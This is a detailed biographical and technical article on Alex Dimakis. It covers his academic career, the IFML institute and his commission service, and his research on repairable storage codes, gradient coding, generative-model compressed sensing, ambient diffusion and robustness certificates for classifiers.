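# Alex Dimakis: his career from coding theory to open data and Bespoke Labs

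## Education, posts and honors

Alexandros G. (Alex) Dimakis is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Bespoke Labs, a company that makes data and practice environments for training AI models. He became known for codes that let a large storage system rebuild the contents of a failed machine while sending little data over the network. At the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), he turned to machine learning, helped lead a national research institute and directed a center for generative AI.

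Dimakis began in information theory, which studies how far one can compress data and how much of it one can send reliably over a noisy channel. He has also worked in coding theory and machine learning. Coding theory studies how to add redundancy to data so that the original can be recovered when some of it is lost or altered. Machine learning studies algorithms that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He has worked on data throughout his career, first on how to keep it safe when machines fail and now on which data a model should learn from.

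### Degrees and university posts

Dimakis earned his engineering diploma from the National Technical University of Athens in 2003. He then earned a master's degree (2005) and a doctorate (2008) from Berkeley, both in electrical engineering and computer sciences. His UT Austin faculty page, *Alex Dimakis*, and the IEEE Information Theory Society give the same dates. He held a Microsoft Research fellowship in 2007–2008, according to UT Austin's *Short Bio*.

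Dimakis's dissertation is titled *Coding and Message-Passing for Large-Scale Storage and Inference*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, lists his advisers as Kannan Ramchandran, a Berkeley electrical engineer, and Martin Wainwright. Wainwright's research group page also lists Dimakis among its alumni.

The message-passing algorithms in the second half of that title let the nodes of a network compute an answer together by exchanging small summaries with their neighbors. Inference means estimating quantities that nobody has observed directly. Both are close to machine learning, so his later change of field looks less abrupt than it would if his doctorate had dealt with storage alone.

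In 2009 he was a postdoctoral scholar at the Center for the Mathematics of Information (Caltech, *Alex Dimakis*). He stayed at most a year, because he joined the engineering faculty of the University of Southern California (USC) in the same year, where he remained until 2012. He kept working with his old adviser, Ramchandran, who was still at Berkeley. In April 2010, Dimakis, Ramchandran and colleagues (2010) released a paper on storing data in coded form.

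He next joined the department of electrical and computer engineering at UT Austin, his longest post so far. As an associate professor, he held the endowed Fluor Centennial Teaching Fellowship in Engineering, according to *Alex Dimakis*, a profile from WNCG, the university's wireless research group. He was still an associate professor in August 2020 and had become a full professor by the time he served on a national AI commission in 2022 and 2023.

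Dimakis's interests moved from information theory toward machine learning during these years. UT Austin's faculty page still gives his focus as distributed storage, network coding and message passing, and describes him as an associate editor of a signal processing journal, a job that ended in 2015. The newer *Short Bio* lists generative AI first. The balance had already shifted by 2017. For that year his homepage, *Alexandros G. Dimakis (Alex Dimakis)*, lists six papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning and two at the International Symposium on Information Theory. His professional service changed in a similar way. He was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* from 2014 to 2019, and then chaired the technical program committee of the 2021 MLSys conference, which covers machine learning and the computer systems that run it. He also stayed active in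 information theory, as lead editor for the first issue of a new IEEE journal on the subject.

His return to Berkeley is harder to date. On January 25, 2024, UT Austin called him one of its professors in *New Texas Center Will Create Generative AI Computing Cluster*. A May 2025 copy of his UT Austin faculty page, *Alex Dimakis*, lists him as an adjunct professor, which at American universities usually means a part-time or honorary tie. He gave up the full post during those sixteen months, and the Berkeley appointment most likely dates from the same period. Profiles elsewhere have been updated slowly. *Alexandros (Alex) G. Dimakis*, from the Greek AI and algorithms research unit Archimedes, gives Berkeley in its heading but UT Austin in the biography.

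### IFML and the Center for Generative AI

His largest administrative role at Austin was co-director of the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF chose UT Austin to lead the institute in August 2020 and awarded it $20 million, out of more than $100 million for five new AI institutes nationwide, according to UT Austin (2020). Adam Klivans, the computer scientist who led the bid, became director. The founding partners were the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research. At the same time, UT Austin set up a permanent Machine Learning Laboratory, also under Klivans, to house the institute on campus.

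"Foundations" here means general methods, which the institute's researchers would then test on practical problems. Klivans said the work was needed because modern datasets are often scattered or noisy, and existing techniques handle them badly. Another reason was the amount of computing needed. Programs that recognize and label images could not keep up with the volume of video that people upload every day, and Dimakis said the institute would design algorithms to train video models efficiently. Facebook, an industry partner, hoped to use them to make its platform easier for people with visual impairments. Researchers also planned tests with the university's medical school to see whether the algorithms could shorten the wait for a diagnosis from a medical scan. Netflix, YouTube, Dell Technologies and the city of Austin agreed to help put the research into practice. These were plans at the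 launch, and the announcement doesn't show how many succeeded.

The institute's teaching plans included an online master's degree in AI, undergraduate research, and online courses for high-school students and working professionals. UT Austin announced the master's program, priced close to $10,000, about a year before it launched the Center for Generative AI.

In July 2025 the NSF renewed its support with another $20 million over five years. UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability* says the new agenda covers how best to train and fine-tune large models, how to make neural networks robust and interpretable, and how to adapt models to areas such as protein engineering and health. Klivans committed the institute to open-source development on the grounds that machine learning is often proprietary and hard to use. The partnership had also grown and now included Stanford,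 Caltech, the University of California, Los Angeles, the Santa Fe Institute, Boston College, the University of Nevada, Reno, and Berkeley, so Dimakis's move to Berkeley did not necessarily end his involvement.

He evidently had a leading role in the institute as late as July 2025, but it is less clear whether he is still co-director. The renewal announcement names only Klivans, as director. In the same month, however, when Dimakis was already an adjunct, UT Austin presented a podcast with Klivans, Dimakis and their colleague Sanjay Shakkottai as the institute's leaders. IFML also lists Dimakis and Klivans as hosts of its own podcast series. The only directory that calls him co-director, AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid*, is undated and lists two other posts he has since left, so it is not good evidence of his current title.

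UT Austin launched the Center for Generative AI in January 2024 around a new computing cluster with 600 NVIDIA H100 processors, chips that speed up AI training. The university described the cluster as among the largest in academia. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which already ran the most powerful supercomputer at any American university, agreed to host the cluster under the name Vista, and it was in production by September 2024. The generative AI center's leaders wanted to apply the kind of algorithms that IFML studies to large problems, with partners from industry, health care and government. They started with biosciences, health care, computer vision and language processing.

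Dimakis was the center's first director and used its launch to argue for open models and open data. His frequent co-author Shakkottai now directs it, according to the team list in UT Austin's *Powering the Future of Generative AI*. Dimakis is on the executive committee with Klivans and Sujay Sanghavi, another co-author.

### The Chamber of Commerce commission

While at Austin, Dimakis served on a commission that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, formed in 2022 to advise policymakers on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson, co-chaired it. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies (Salesforce, LiveRamp, Bank of America, IBM and LinkedIn) and three for think tanks. Dimakis and Conrad Tucker, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, were the only two from universities.

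The members spent about a year gathering evidence. They heard more than 87 expert witnesses at five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and issued three requests for written information. They concluded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy and might weaken individual rights, a notable finding given the report's sponsor.

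The commissioners wanted lawmakers to start by enforcing existing laws and to write new ones only to fill gaps. New laws should deal with the uses and outcomes of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. The commissioners recommended a risk-based approach, in which a system's obligations grow with the harm it could do. For example, a program that screens job applicants would face more scrutiny than one that sorts holiday photographs. Because legislation can go out of date quickly, they also favored "soft law", meaning nonbinding standards and voluntary practices that companies develop with government and civil society. This preference makes their call for regulation much milder than one would expect from their warning about failing to regulate.

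The report also recommended AI education in schools, retraining for workers, easier visas for skilled immigrants and better testing of military AI. It was a joint report and does not show each member's own views, so Dimakis may have pressed for the risk-based approach or simply accepted it as a reasonable compromise.

### Honors

His honors also shift from coding to learning, although not all have a published reason. Berkeley gave him its Eli Jury award in 2008 for his dissertation. In 2011 he won a CAREER award, the NSF's grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. UT Austin lists both awards but does not specify further what work either one recognized. He received a Google faculty research award in 2012 and a Young Investigator award from the Army Research Office in 2014.

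The Information Theory Society gave Dimakis its 2018 James L. Massey Award for "contributions to coding for distributed storage, content caching, and decentralized erasure codes", and for "excellence in teaching". Content caching means keeping copies of popular files close to the people who will request them. An erasure code turns k pieces of data into n coded pieces, so that the data can be recovered even if some of the coded pieces are lost. In a decentralized erasure code, the machines in a network make their coded pieces without a central coordinator. The citation does not include machine learning, which by then took up much of his time.

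The IEEE, the largest professional association for electrical engineers, made Dimakis a Fellow in 2022 for "contributions to distributed coding and learning". Students in the university's master's program in information technology management voted him faculty member of the year for 2022. He has also shared several best-paper awards, including a joint prize in 2012 from the IEEE's communications and information theory societies for work on storage.

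## Codes that repair failed storage cheaply

### The repair problem

Large storage systems spread data over many machines, called nodes, and in a system with thousands of nodes some fail every day. The simplest protection is replication, which means keeping several full copies of the data, typically three, on different nodes. When one copy is lost, a new node downloads a surviving one, so it downloads exactly as much as it stores. But three copies take up three times as much disk space as one.

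Erasure codes need far less space for the same safety. They turn the k pieces of a file into n coded pieces, each stored on its own node. With the most efficient of these codes, known as maximum distance separable (MDS) codes, any k coded pieces are enough to recover the file. No code can recover it from fewer, since k pieces together are only as large as the file. Reed-Solomon codes, which date from 1960, are the standard choice.

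Repair is the weak point because no other node holds a copy of a failed node's piece. The replacement node, or newcomer, therefore downloads k pieces, rebuilds the whole file, computes the one piece it needs and discards the rest. It downloads k times as much data as it keeps, which researchers commonly believed was unavoidable.

In 2007, while Dimakis was still a doctoral student, *Network Coding for Distributed Storage Systems* showed that a node replacing a failed one can in fact download much less data. He wrote the paper with Brighten Godfrey, also at Berkeley, and his two advisers, Ramchandran and Wainwright. In 2008, they released a longer version under the same title with Yunnan Wu of Microsoft Research.

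Their main example is a file of 2 Mb (megabits). A (4,2) code, meaning n = 4 and k = 2, turns it into four coded pieces of 1 Mb, one per node, and any two nodes are enough to recover the file. Suppose the fourth node fails. With ordinary repair, the replacement node downloads two whole pieces, 2 Mb, to create one 1 Mb piece. In the new method, each node keeps its 1 Mb as two packets of 0.5 Mb. Each of the three surviving nodes multiplies its packets by random numbers, adds them together and sends the resulting 0.5 Mb packet. The replacement node mixes the three packets it receives into two new ones, which it stores. It has downloaded 1.5 Mb, and any two of the four nodes can again recover the file. Network coding is the general name for letting machines combine data before they pass it on.

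*A Survey on Network Codes for Distributed Storage* (Dimakis, Ramchandran and colleagues, 2010) gives a version that one can check by hand. The file consists of four blocks, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and each of four nodes stores two blocks. The first node holds A1 and A2. If it fails, the three surviving nodes send one block each, B2, A2 + B2 and A1 + A2 + B2. The plus sign stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so adding the same block twice cancels it out. The replacement node adds the first two blocks to get A2 and the last two to get A1, so it downloads three blocks instead of four. In this repair the surviving nodes only forward blocks they already hold, but to repair the fourth node, the second node has to compute and send B1 + B2.

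### Why 1.5 Mb is the minimum

To prove that no method could use less, Dimakis and his co-authors drew the history of a storage system as a network of pipes, which they called an information flow graph. The file enters at a source. Each storage node is a pipe whose capacity is the amount of data it stores. A newcomer is another pipe, fed by links from the d surviving nodes it contacts. Each link has capacity β, the amount of data sent over it. A reader who wants the file connects to any k nodes. A cut is a set of pipes and links whose removal separates the reader from the source. If the smallest cut has a total capacity below the file's size, the reader cannot recover the file.

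In the example, a reader might connect to the newcomer and one survivor. The survivor supplies 1 Mb. The newcomer can add only the 2β it received from the other two survivors, because the reader already has everything the first survivor stores. The smallest cut is therefore 1 + 2β. The reader needs 2 Mb, so β must be at least 0.5 Mb, and the newcomer must download at least 1.5 Mb over its three links.

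That argument shows that 1.5 Mb is necessary. To show that it is also enough, they used known theorems about multicasting, in which one source sends the same data to many receivers. In a storage system, the receivers are all the possible readers. Every receiver can recover the data if the smallest cut to each one is at least as large as the data and the nodes in between combine what they receive. Random linear combinations work with high probability, as long as the nodes draw the multipliers from a large enough set of numbers.

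The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let M be the size of the file, k the number of nodes that must suffice to recover it, and d the number of survivors a newcomer contacts. Suppose each node stores the minimum, M/k. A reader then needs M/k of fresh data from every one of its k nodes. In the worst case all k are newcomers, and the last of them downloaded partly from the other k − 1. Only its remaining d − k + 1 links carry anything new, so each must carry at least M/(k(d − k + 1)). With d links, the repair bandwidth is

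Md/(k(d − k + 1)).

In the example, M = 2, k = 2 and d = 3, so the newcomer downloads 6/4 = 1.5 Mb. If it contacts only two survivors, it downloads 2 Mb, the whole file, so the saving depends on contacting more than k nodes. Larger codes save more. With n = 14 and k = 7, a newcomer that contacts all 13 survivors downloads 13/49 of the file, or about 27%.

Repair bandwidth falls further if each node stores slightly more than M/k. In 2008, Dimakis and colleagues worked out the whole trade-off curve between storage and repair bandwidth and named the codes on it regenerating codes. The formula above applies to the minimum-storage codes at one end of the curve. With the minimum-bandwidth codes at the other end, a newcomer keeps everything it downloads, which is 2Md/(2kd − k² + k), or 1.2 Mb in the (4,2) example.

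| Method, for the 2 Mb file | Stored per node | Downloaded per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair | 1 Mb | 2 Mb |
| Minimum-storage regenerating code | 1 Mb | 1.5 Mb |
| Minimum-bandwidth regenerating code | 1.2 Mb | 1.2 Mb |

### The simulations and a correction

The savings in a real system were harder to establish. In the 2007 version, Dimakis and colleagues compared regenerating codes with the best earlier design, Hybrid, in which one node keeps a full copy of the file and makes new pieces from it. They used a simple model, with failure rates estimated from records of when nodes were online in four networks. On PlanetLab, a fairly stable research network, regenerating codes with k = 7 used about 25% less bandwidth than Hybrid for the same availability. On Gnutella, a file-sharing network where nodes came and went quickly, the codes used very slightly more.

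The formula behind those results was wrong. For a newcomer that contacts just k = 7 nodes, it gave a minimum download of 0.16M, while the 2008 formula gives 0.25M. In 2007 the team had allowed for overlapping data at only one newcomer and assumed that the reader's other k − 1 nodes each supplied their full amount. After many repairs, those nodes may also be former newcomers with overlapping contents. The correction also overturned the claim that the extra download becomes negligible as k grows. Under the new formula, when k is large, a newcomer that contacts only k nodes downloads almost twice the size of a minimum piece.

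In the 2008 simulation, the team assumed that newcomers contact all the survivors. On one of the four traces, minimum-bandwidth codes used about 3.7% less bandwidth than Hybrid, while minimum-storage codes used 44% more bandwidth but 28% less disk space. The remaining argument for regenerating codes over Hybrid was mostly that they are simpler, since they do not depend on one special node with a full copy.

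The journal version appeared in September 2010 and won two prizes. The IEEE Information Theory Society (2011) listed it in *Data Storage Paper Awards* as the best paper of 2010 chosen by the IEEE's technical committee on data storage. In June 2012 the society announced that the five authors had also won the *2012 IEEE Communications Society and Information Theory Society Joint Paper Award*.

### From network traffic to disk reads

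Regenerating codes had drawbacks for a data center. In the (4,2) method with random multipliers, the newcomer's packets differ from those on the failed node. Coding theorists call this functional repair. The system has to keep updating its decoding rules, and it gradually loses the uncoded blocks that let users read a file directly. Exact repair, which restores the same blocks, avoids both problems but is harder to achieve. In their survey, Dimakis and colleagues reported minimum-storage codes with exact repair at the lowest possible bandwidth only for k/n up to 1/2, which means storing at least twice the size of the file.

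The second drawback is disk access. Repair bandwidth is lowest when a newcomer contacts every survivor, but then every survivor has to read its disks. *Simple Regenerating Codes* (2011) suggested that disk access, more than the network, was the main bottleneck in cloud storage. Dimakis wrote the paper with Dimitris Papailiopoulos, also at USC, Jianqiang Luo of Wayne State University, and Cheng Huang and Jin Li of Microsoft Research. In the simplest of their codes, the system encodes two halves of a file separately, one into pieces x1, x2 and so on, the other into y1, y2 and so on. It also stores the sums x1 + y1, x2 + y2 and so on, and no node holds two items with the same number. If x1 is lost, a newcomer recovers it by reading y1 and x1 + y1 and adding them. In exchange, the system stores 50% more data than it would with an MDS code.

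A block's locality is the number of other blocks needed to rebuild it. Three groups, one of them led by Papailiopoulos, arrived at this measure independently, according to *Optimal Locally Repairable Codes and Connections to Matroid Theory* (2013). In *On the Locality of Codeword Symbols* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Gopalan, Huang, Simitci and Yekhanin found how much redundancy a linear code needs for a given locality. Papailiopoulos and Dimakis extended the result to all codes in *Locally Repairable Codes* (2012). Smaller repair groups make a code less tolerant of failures. The smallest number of lost blocks that can destroy a file is n − k + 1 for an MDS code, but at most n − k − ⌈k/r⌉ + 2 if every block has locality r, where the brackets mean rounding up.

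### The Facebook tests

*XORing Elephants* (Sathiamoorthy, Dimakis and colleagues, 2013) describes such a code, built for Facebook's storage software. Maheswaran (Mahesh) Sathiamoorthy, who later co-founded Bespoke Labs with Dimakis, worked on it at USC with Papailiopoulos and Megasthenis Asteris. Three Facebook engineers, Ramkumar Vadali, Scott Chen and Dhruba Borthakur, were co-authors.

Facebook already used a Reed-Solomon code for rarely read files. The code added four parity blocks, computed from the data, to every ten data blocks. But only 8% of the data in one 3,000-node cluster was encoded this way. Twenty or more nodes failed on a typical day, and the team estimated that repair traffic would saturate the network if half of the data used the code.

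The new code keeps the ten data blocks and four Reed-Solomon parity blocks and adds local parities. S1 is the XOR of data blocks 1 to 5, and S2 is the XOR of blocks 6 to 10. If block 3 is lost, the system rebuilds it by reading blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 and S1 and XORing them. A third local parity, S3, covers the four Reed-Solomon parities. The team showed that the XOR of S1, S2 and S3 is zero, so the system can compute S3 from the other two instead of storing it. Rebuilding a lost Reed-Solomon parity therefore also takes five reads, three for the remaining Reed-Solomon parities and two for S1 and S2.

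| Scheme | Blocks stored per 10 data blocks | Blocks read to repair one | Losses it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Facebook's Reed-Solomon code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Locally repairable code | 16 | 5 | 4 |

The team first tested the code on machines rented from Amazon's EC2 service. They loaded two clusters of 50 storage nodes with the same files and shut down nodes in the same pattern. The new code read 41% to 52% as much data as the Reed-Solomon code, and repairs finished 25% to 45% sooner. They also ran ordinary computing jobs with about a fifth of the required blocks missing. Reed-Solomon repair delayed the jobs by 23 minutes on average and local repair by 9. (A table in the paper has these results the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

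At Facebook, they tested both codes on existing files in a 35-node test cluster, shutting down one node under each code. The system read 1.32 GB per lost block with Reed-Solomon and 0.58 GB with the new code. Total repair time fell from 26 to 19 minutes, even though more blocks were lost in the run with the new code. One shutdown per code is limited evidence, but the reduction is close to what the design predicts. Because most files on the cluster were small, the new code took up 27% more space than Reed-Solomon instead of the expected 14%.

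That extra space is the code's main drawback. The local code guarantees recovery from any four lost blocks, while a Reed-Solomon code with the same 16 blocks would survive any six. Local repair can also fail when two blocks in the same group are missing, which forces the system to use the slower Reed-Solomon method. But faster repairs leave less time for further failures. Assuming that nodes fail independently, the team estimated that the average time until data loss was about 37 times as long as with Facebook's existing code.

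Microsoft had already put codes of this kind into service. Huang, Simitci and colleagues described them in 2012 in *Erasure Coding in Windows Azure Storage*. Two members of that team, Huang and Li, were also Dimakis's co-authors on simple regenerating codes. The paper's small example has six data fragments in two groups of three, a local parity for each group and two parities computed from all six. Repairing a data fragment takes three reads instead of six, and the code survives any three losses and 86% of possible four-fragment losses. According to a Princeton University talk announcement, *Local erasure coding for data storage*, the codes were also due to ship in Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012.

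Large companies have since adopted local codes widely. *Making Wide Stripes Practical* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Facebook as users, although the 2013 tests at Facebook covered only a test cluster. To save more space, companies now spread data over many more blocks with very few parities, so local repair again requires many reads. With 128 data blocks in two groups, replacing one block means reading from 64 nodes. Yu and colleagues make the local parities add up to one of the global parities, an idea similar to the unstored parity in the Facebook code. Their codes shorten repairs of single failures by up to 41%.

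### Gradient coding

Dimakis later used the same kind of redundancy to deal with computers that are slow rather than broken. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2016) applied it to training a machine-learning model on several machines at once. Each machine, or worker, computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that worker's share of the data. A central machine adds up the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round. It has to wait for the slowest worker, and in the team's measurements on cheap EC2 machines, some workers took up to five times as long as usual to send their results.

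Their basic example has three workers and three parts of the data, with gradients g1, g2 and g3. The central machine needs g1 + g2 + g3. Each worker holds two of the three parts and sends one combination:

- worker 1 sends ½g1 + g2;
- worker 2 sends g2 − g3;
- worker 3 sends ½g1 + g3.

The central machine needs only two of the three messages, and any two will do. It doubles the first and subtracts the second if worker 3 is slow, adds the first and third if worker 2 is slow, and adds the second to twice the third if worker 1 is slow. The workers send the same messages regardless of which one will be slow.

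Tolerating any s slow workers requires extra computation, because the system must give each part of the data to at least s + 1 workers. Otherwise, all the workers that hold some part could be late together. In the example, every worker does twice the work. This matters little if the machines spend most of their time sending data, as they did in several of the tests, but it adds a lot of time when computation is the bottleneck. Tandon and colleagues reduced the extra work for cases where slow workers are still useful. If a slow worker takes at most twice as long as the others, each normal worker in a group of three processes 4/9 of the data instead of 2/3, but must send two messages.

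The team also compared gradient coding with the common practice of ignoring late workers. On a public dataset about employee access at Amazon, with 10 to 30 cheap machines, gradient coding produced models that did better on data held back from training. Part of the gain came from a faster training method, which the team considered unstable without full gradients. The models were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on those. Tandon and colleagues left open whether settling for an approximate gradient would reduce the duplicated work. *Gradient Coding from Cyclic MDS Codes and Expander Graphs* (2017) presents such a scheme, in which each part of the data can go to fewer than s + 1 workers and the error grows with the number of late workers.

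## Generative models and robustness certificates

### From sparsity to generative models

Erasure codes add redundancy to data, but photographs and medical scans already contain some. Compressed sensing uses this redundancy to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. At UT Austin, partly with IFML funding, Dimakis and his students changed how the field describes the redundancy, replacing a fixed mathematical rule with a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind. Dimakis titled one talk on the subject "Generative models are the new sparsity".

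In compressed sensing, the unknown signal x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A device takes m measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers, so that

y = Ax + noise,

where y holds the measurements and A the weights. If m is smaller than n, many different signals fit the same measurements. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 5 cannot tell whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The usual way out is to assume that x is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, perhaps after a standard transformation of the image. Lasso, a common algorithm, looks for a signal that fits the measurements and penalizes entries that differ from zero.

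Sparsity is a loose description of a face or a handwritten digit, since most sparse images look like neither. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assumed instead that x is close to something a trained generator G can produce. The generator turns a short list z of k numbers into an image with n entries. Ashish Bora, Ajil Jalal, Eric Price and Dimakis proceeded as follows:

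1. Take the measurements y.
2. Pick a random z, generate the image G(z) and calculate the measurements it would have given, A G(z).
3. Adjust z by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the mismatch ||A G(z) − y||².
4. When the mismatch stops falling, return G(z) as the reconstruction.

The generator's training does not involve A, so the same generator works with different measuring devices. In the experiments, the team also added a small penalty on large values of z and ran the search from several random starting points.

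They proved that about kd log n random measurements are enough, up to a constant factor, for a generator with d layers of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For any other generator the number is roughly k log L. Here L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The proof rests on showing that when two images from the generator differ clearly, their measurements differ too. An image that fits the measurements must then be close to the right one. With high probability, the error is at most

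6 × (distance from x to the nearest image G can produce) + 3 × (size of the noise) + 2ε,

where ε is how far the search ended from the best possible fit. The first term is large if the generator cannot produce the true image, and the last is large if the search fails.

The team tested the method on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with k = 20, and on celebrity faces with 12,288 values each, with k = 100. On digits, the method was as accurate with 25 measurements as Lasso was with 400, but it stopped improving after about 100, and Lasso became more accurate somewhere above 500. On faces, the method produced reasonable pictures from 500 measurements, while Lasso's were blurry. Lasso was better above 5,000.

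Two further tests suggested that the generator was the bigger problem. When the generator had produced the true image, the search recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements. When the team supplied every pixel of a real face, the reconstruction still had an average error of 0.020 per pixel, compared with 0.028 from 500 measurements. So if the search works as well on real faces as on generated ones, most of the error would remain no matter how many measurements the team took.

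### Posterior sampling and MRI

Researchers worked on both weaknesses. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, a 2021 paper by Jalal, Dimakis, Price and Sushrut Karmalkar, cites several analyses of the search, including one by Dimakis and colleagues that inverts the generator layer by layer. The paper also cites experiments in which invertible generators, whose input is as large as the image, beat generators with a short z.

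The largest practical test was in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where fewer measurements mean a shorter scan. *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors* (Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search for a single best z with posterior sampling, which draws an image at random from those that are plausible given both the model and the measurements. The algorithm starts from random noise. At each step, it adjusts the image to be more likely under the model and to fit the scanner's data better, then adds a little new noise.

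This eases the first weakness because the true image no longer has to lie near a small set of generated ones. For random measurements, Jalal and colleagues proved that the method can recover an image with some extra measurements even if the model gives images of that type a tiny probability. The proof does not cover the frequency measurements that MRI scanners make, but for those they proved that posterior sampling is close to the best possible method if the model's distribution is right. If any algorithm comes within a distance ε of the true image with probability 1 − δ, posterior sampling comes within 2ε with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

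The team trained the model on 14,539 slices of brain scans and used it to reconstruct images of brains, knees and abdomens. On brains, with a third or a sixth of the full data, neural networks built for this task beat the new method on one standard measure of image quality and did worse on another. With less data, the new method did better. It also worked well on abdomens, while two of the competing neural methods became much worse. Two radiologists and a neuroimaging researcher, who did not know which method had made which image, ranked it first for knees and tied with the others for brains and abdomens.

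The main drawback was speed, since processing one high-resolution brain scan took 16 minutes on a graphics card, compared with seconds for the specialized networks. The team also used complete scans with some of the data removed, so they did not show that the method works on scans that were short to begin with. They thought a larger study with radiologists was necessary before any clinical use.

### Learning from damaged data

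The MRI model needed complete scans for training, but in some fields nobody has clean examples. Bora, Price and Dimakis had addressed this problem in 2018 with AmbientGAN, which learns from incomplete measurements of images to generate whole ones. *Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) did the same with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and then makes new ones by starting from pure noise. Giannis Daras, then at UT Austin, led the work with Dimakis, Klivans and others.

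Suppose most pixels are missing from every training image. A network scored only on the pixels it is given could fill the gaps with anything without penalty. To prevent this, Daras and colleagues deleted a further 10% of the surviving pixels and gave the network what was left. They scored its prediction on every pixel in the original damaged image, including those they had just deleted. Nothing in the input shows which gaps count toward the score, so the network does best by predicting all of them well. The researchers compare this to an exam in which students do not know which questions the teacher will grade.

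They proved that the ideal network trained this way predicts the average of the complete images consistent with its input. When images have missing pixels, this result holds only if every pixel has some chance of being scored, so the method cannot learn a pixel that is missing from every image in the dataset.

Quality fell as more pixels were missing from the training images. A common score called FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. For celebrity faces, it rose from 3.3 with intact training images to 11.2 with 80% of pixels missing and 25.5 with 90% missing. For a set of small photographs, it rose from 1.9 to 46.3 with 80% missing.

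Damaged data can also be useful when clean data exist, because diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images. When the team adapted a large public model to 3,000 faces, the model often generated near copies of them. After deleting 80% of the pixels in the training faces, the team found no near copies among the generated images they checked. They did not claim that this protects privacy in general, since a guarantee would need assumptions about the data.

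Another limitation is that the program chooses one pattern of missing pixels and keeps it throughout image generation, so every step ignores part of the current image. *Incomplete Data, Complete Dynamics* (2025) shows that this shortcut leaves a gap between the generated distribution and the true one. The 2023 method also could not handle noisy measurements, a problem Daras, Dimakis and Constantinos Daskalakis worked on in 2024.

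Daras has since continued this line of work without Dimakis. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), which he wrote with Klivans, Daskalakis and others, uses low-quality or unrelated images for only part of the training. Heavy noise hides the difference between blurry and sharp photographs, so blurry ones are still useful for training the noisiest steps. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies the approach to robots that learn from imperfect demonstrations.

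In *Ambient Discrete Diffusion*, the newest result (October 2026), Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues found that the rule for images has to be reversed for text and proteins. In these models, "noise" means hiding words or other symbols, and one visible technical term can reveal a text's subject even when almost everything else is hidden. They therefore train only on the target data when most symbols are hidden. They add related data when few are hidden, because the visible text already makes the subject clear and the model can learn grammar and spelling from the related data. With only 197 examples from one protein family, their method nearly doubled the share of generated proteins that were new, able to fold and in the family, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

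### The largest safe ball

The Lipschitz constant, which set the number of measurements in the 2017 work, is also central to Dimakis's research with Matt Jordan at UT Austin. They studied classifiers, networks that assign an input to a category. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier change its answer, and attackers have broken many proposed defenses soon after publication. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the answer.

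Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, looked for the largest size up to which no change to an image alters a network's answer. If each possible image is a point, the changes up to a given size form a ball around the original. A ReLU network divides the space of images into cells with flat sides, and inside each cell its output follows a linear formula. The algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the cell that contains the image and keeps a list of the walls it has found, ordered by distance from the image. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall and, if the answer stays the same there, adds the walls of the cell behind it. The distance to the first wall where the answer changes is the radius of the largest safe ball.

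Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with 70 and 40 hidden neurons that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For the larger one, GeoCert found an average radius of 0.191, meaning that each pixel could change by up to that much, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the answer changed. It needed 1.3 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming, a general method for optimization problems with yes-or-no choices, found the same radius in 0.9 seconds and was also faster in the other tests. GeoCert's advantage was that stopping it early still gives a valid, if smaller, radius. With five minutes per image on a network where neither method could finish, it certified larger radii than mixed-integer programming in every case.

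### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant gives a quicker certificate. Suppose a classifier's score for "7" is 2 points above its score for "1", and this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 across the ball. Moving the image a distance r can lower the margin by at most 4r. The margin stays above zero as long as 4r is less than 2, which certifies a radius of 2/4 = 0.5. With more than two categories, one repeats the calculation for each rival and keeps the smallest radius.

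The certificate's quality depends on how accurately the local Lipschitz constant is known, which is the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere in the region. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) presented the first method that computes this constant exactly for ReLU networks, under two common measures of distance. Their method, LipMIP, expresses the calculations of the network's output and its slope as one mixed-integer program and finds the maximum slope.

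They then measured the error of faster methods on networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish 1s from 7s. The last column below applies each average error to the example, where the true constant is 4.

| Method | Average time | Error in the constant | Radius in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0% | 0.50 |
| LipLP, a simplified LipMIP | 0.2 s | +39% | 0.36 |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.31 |
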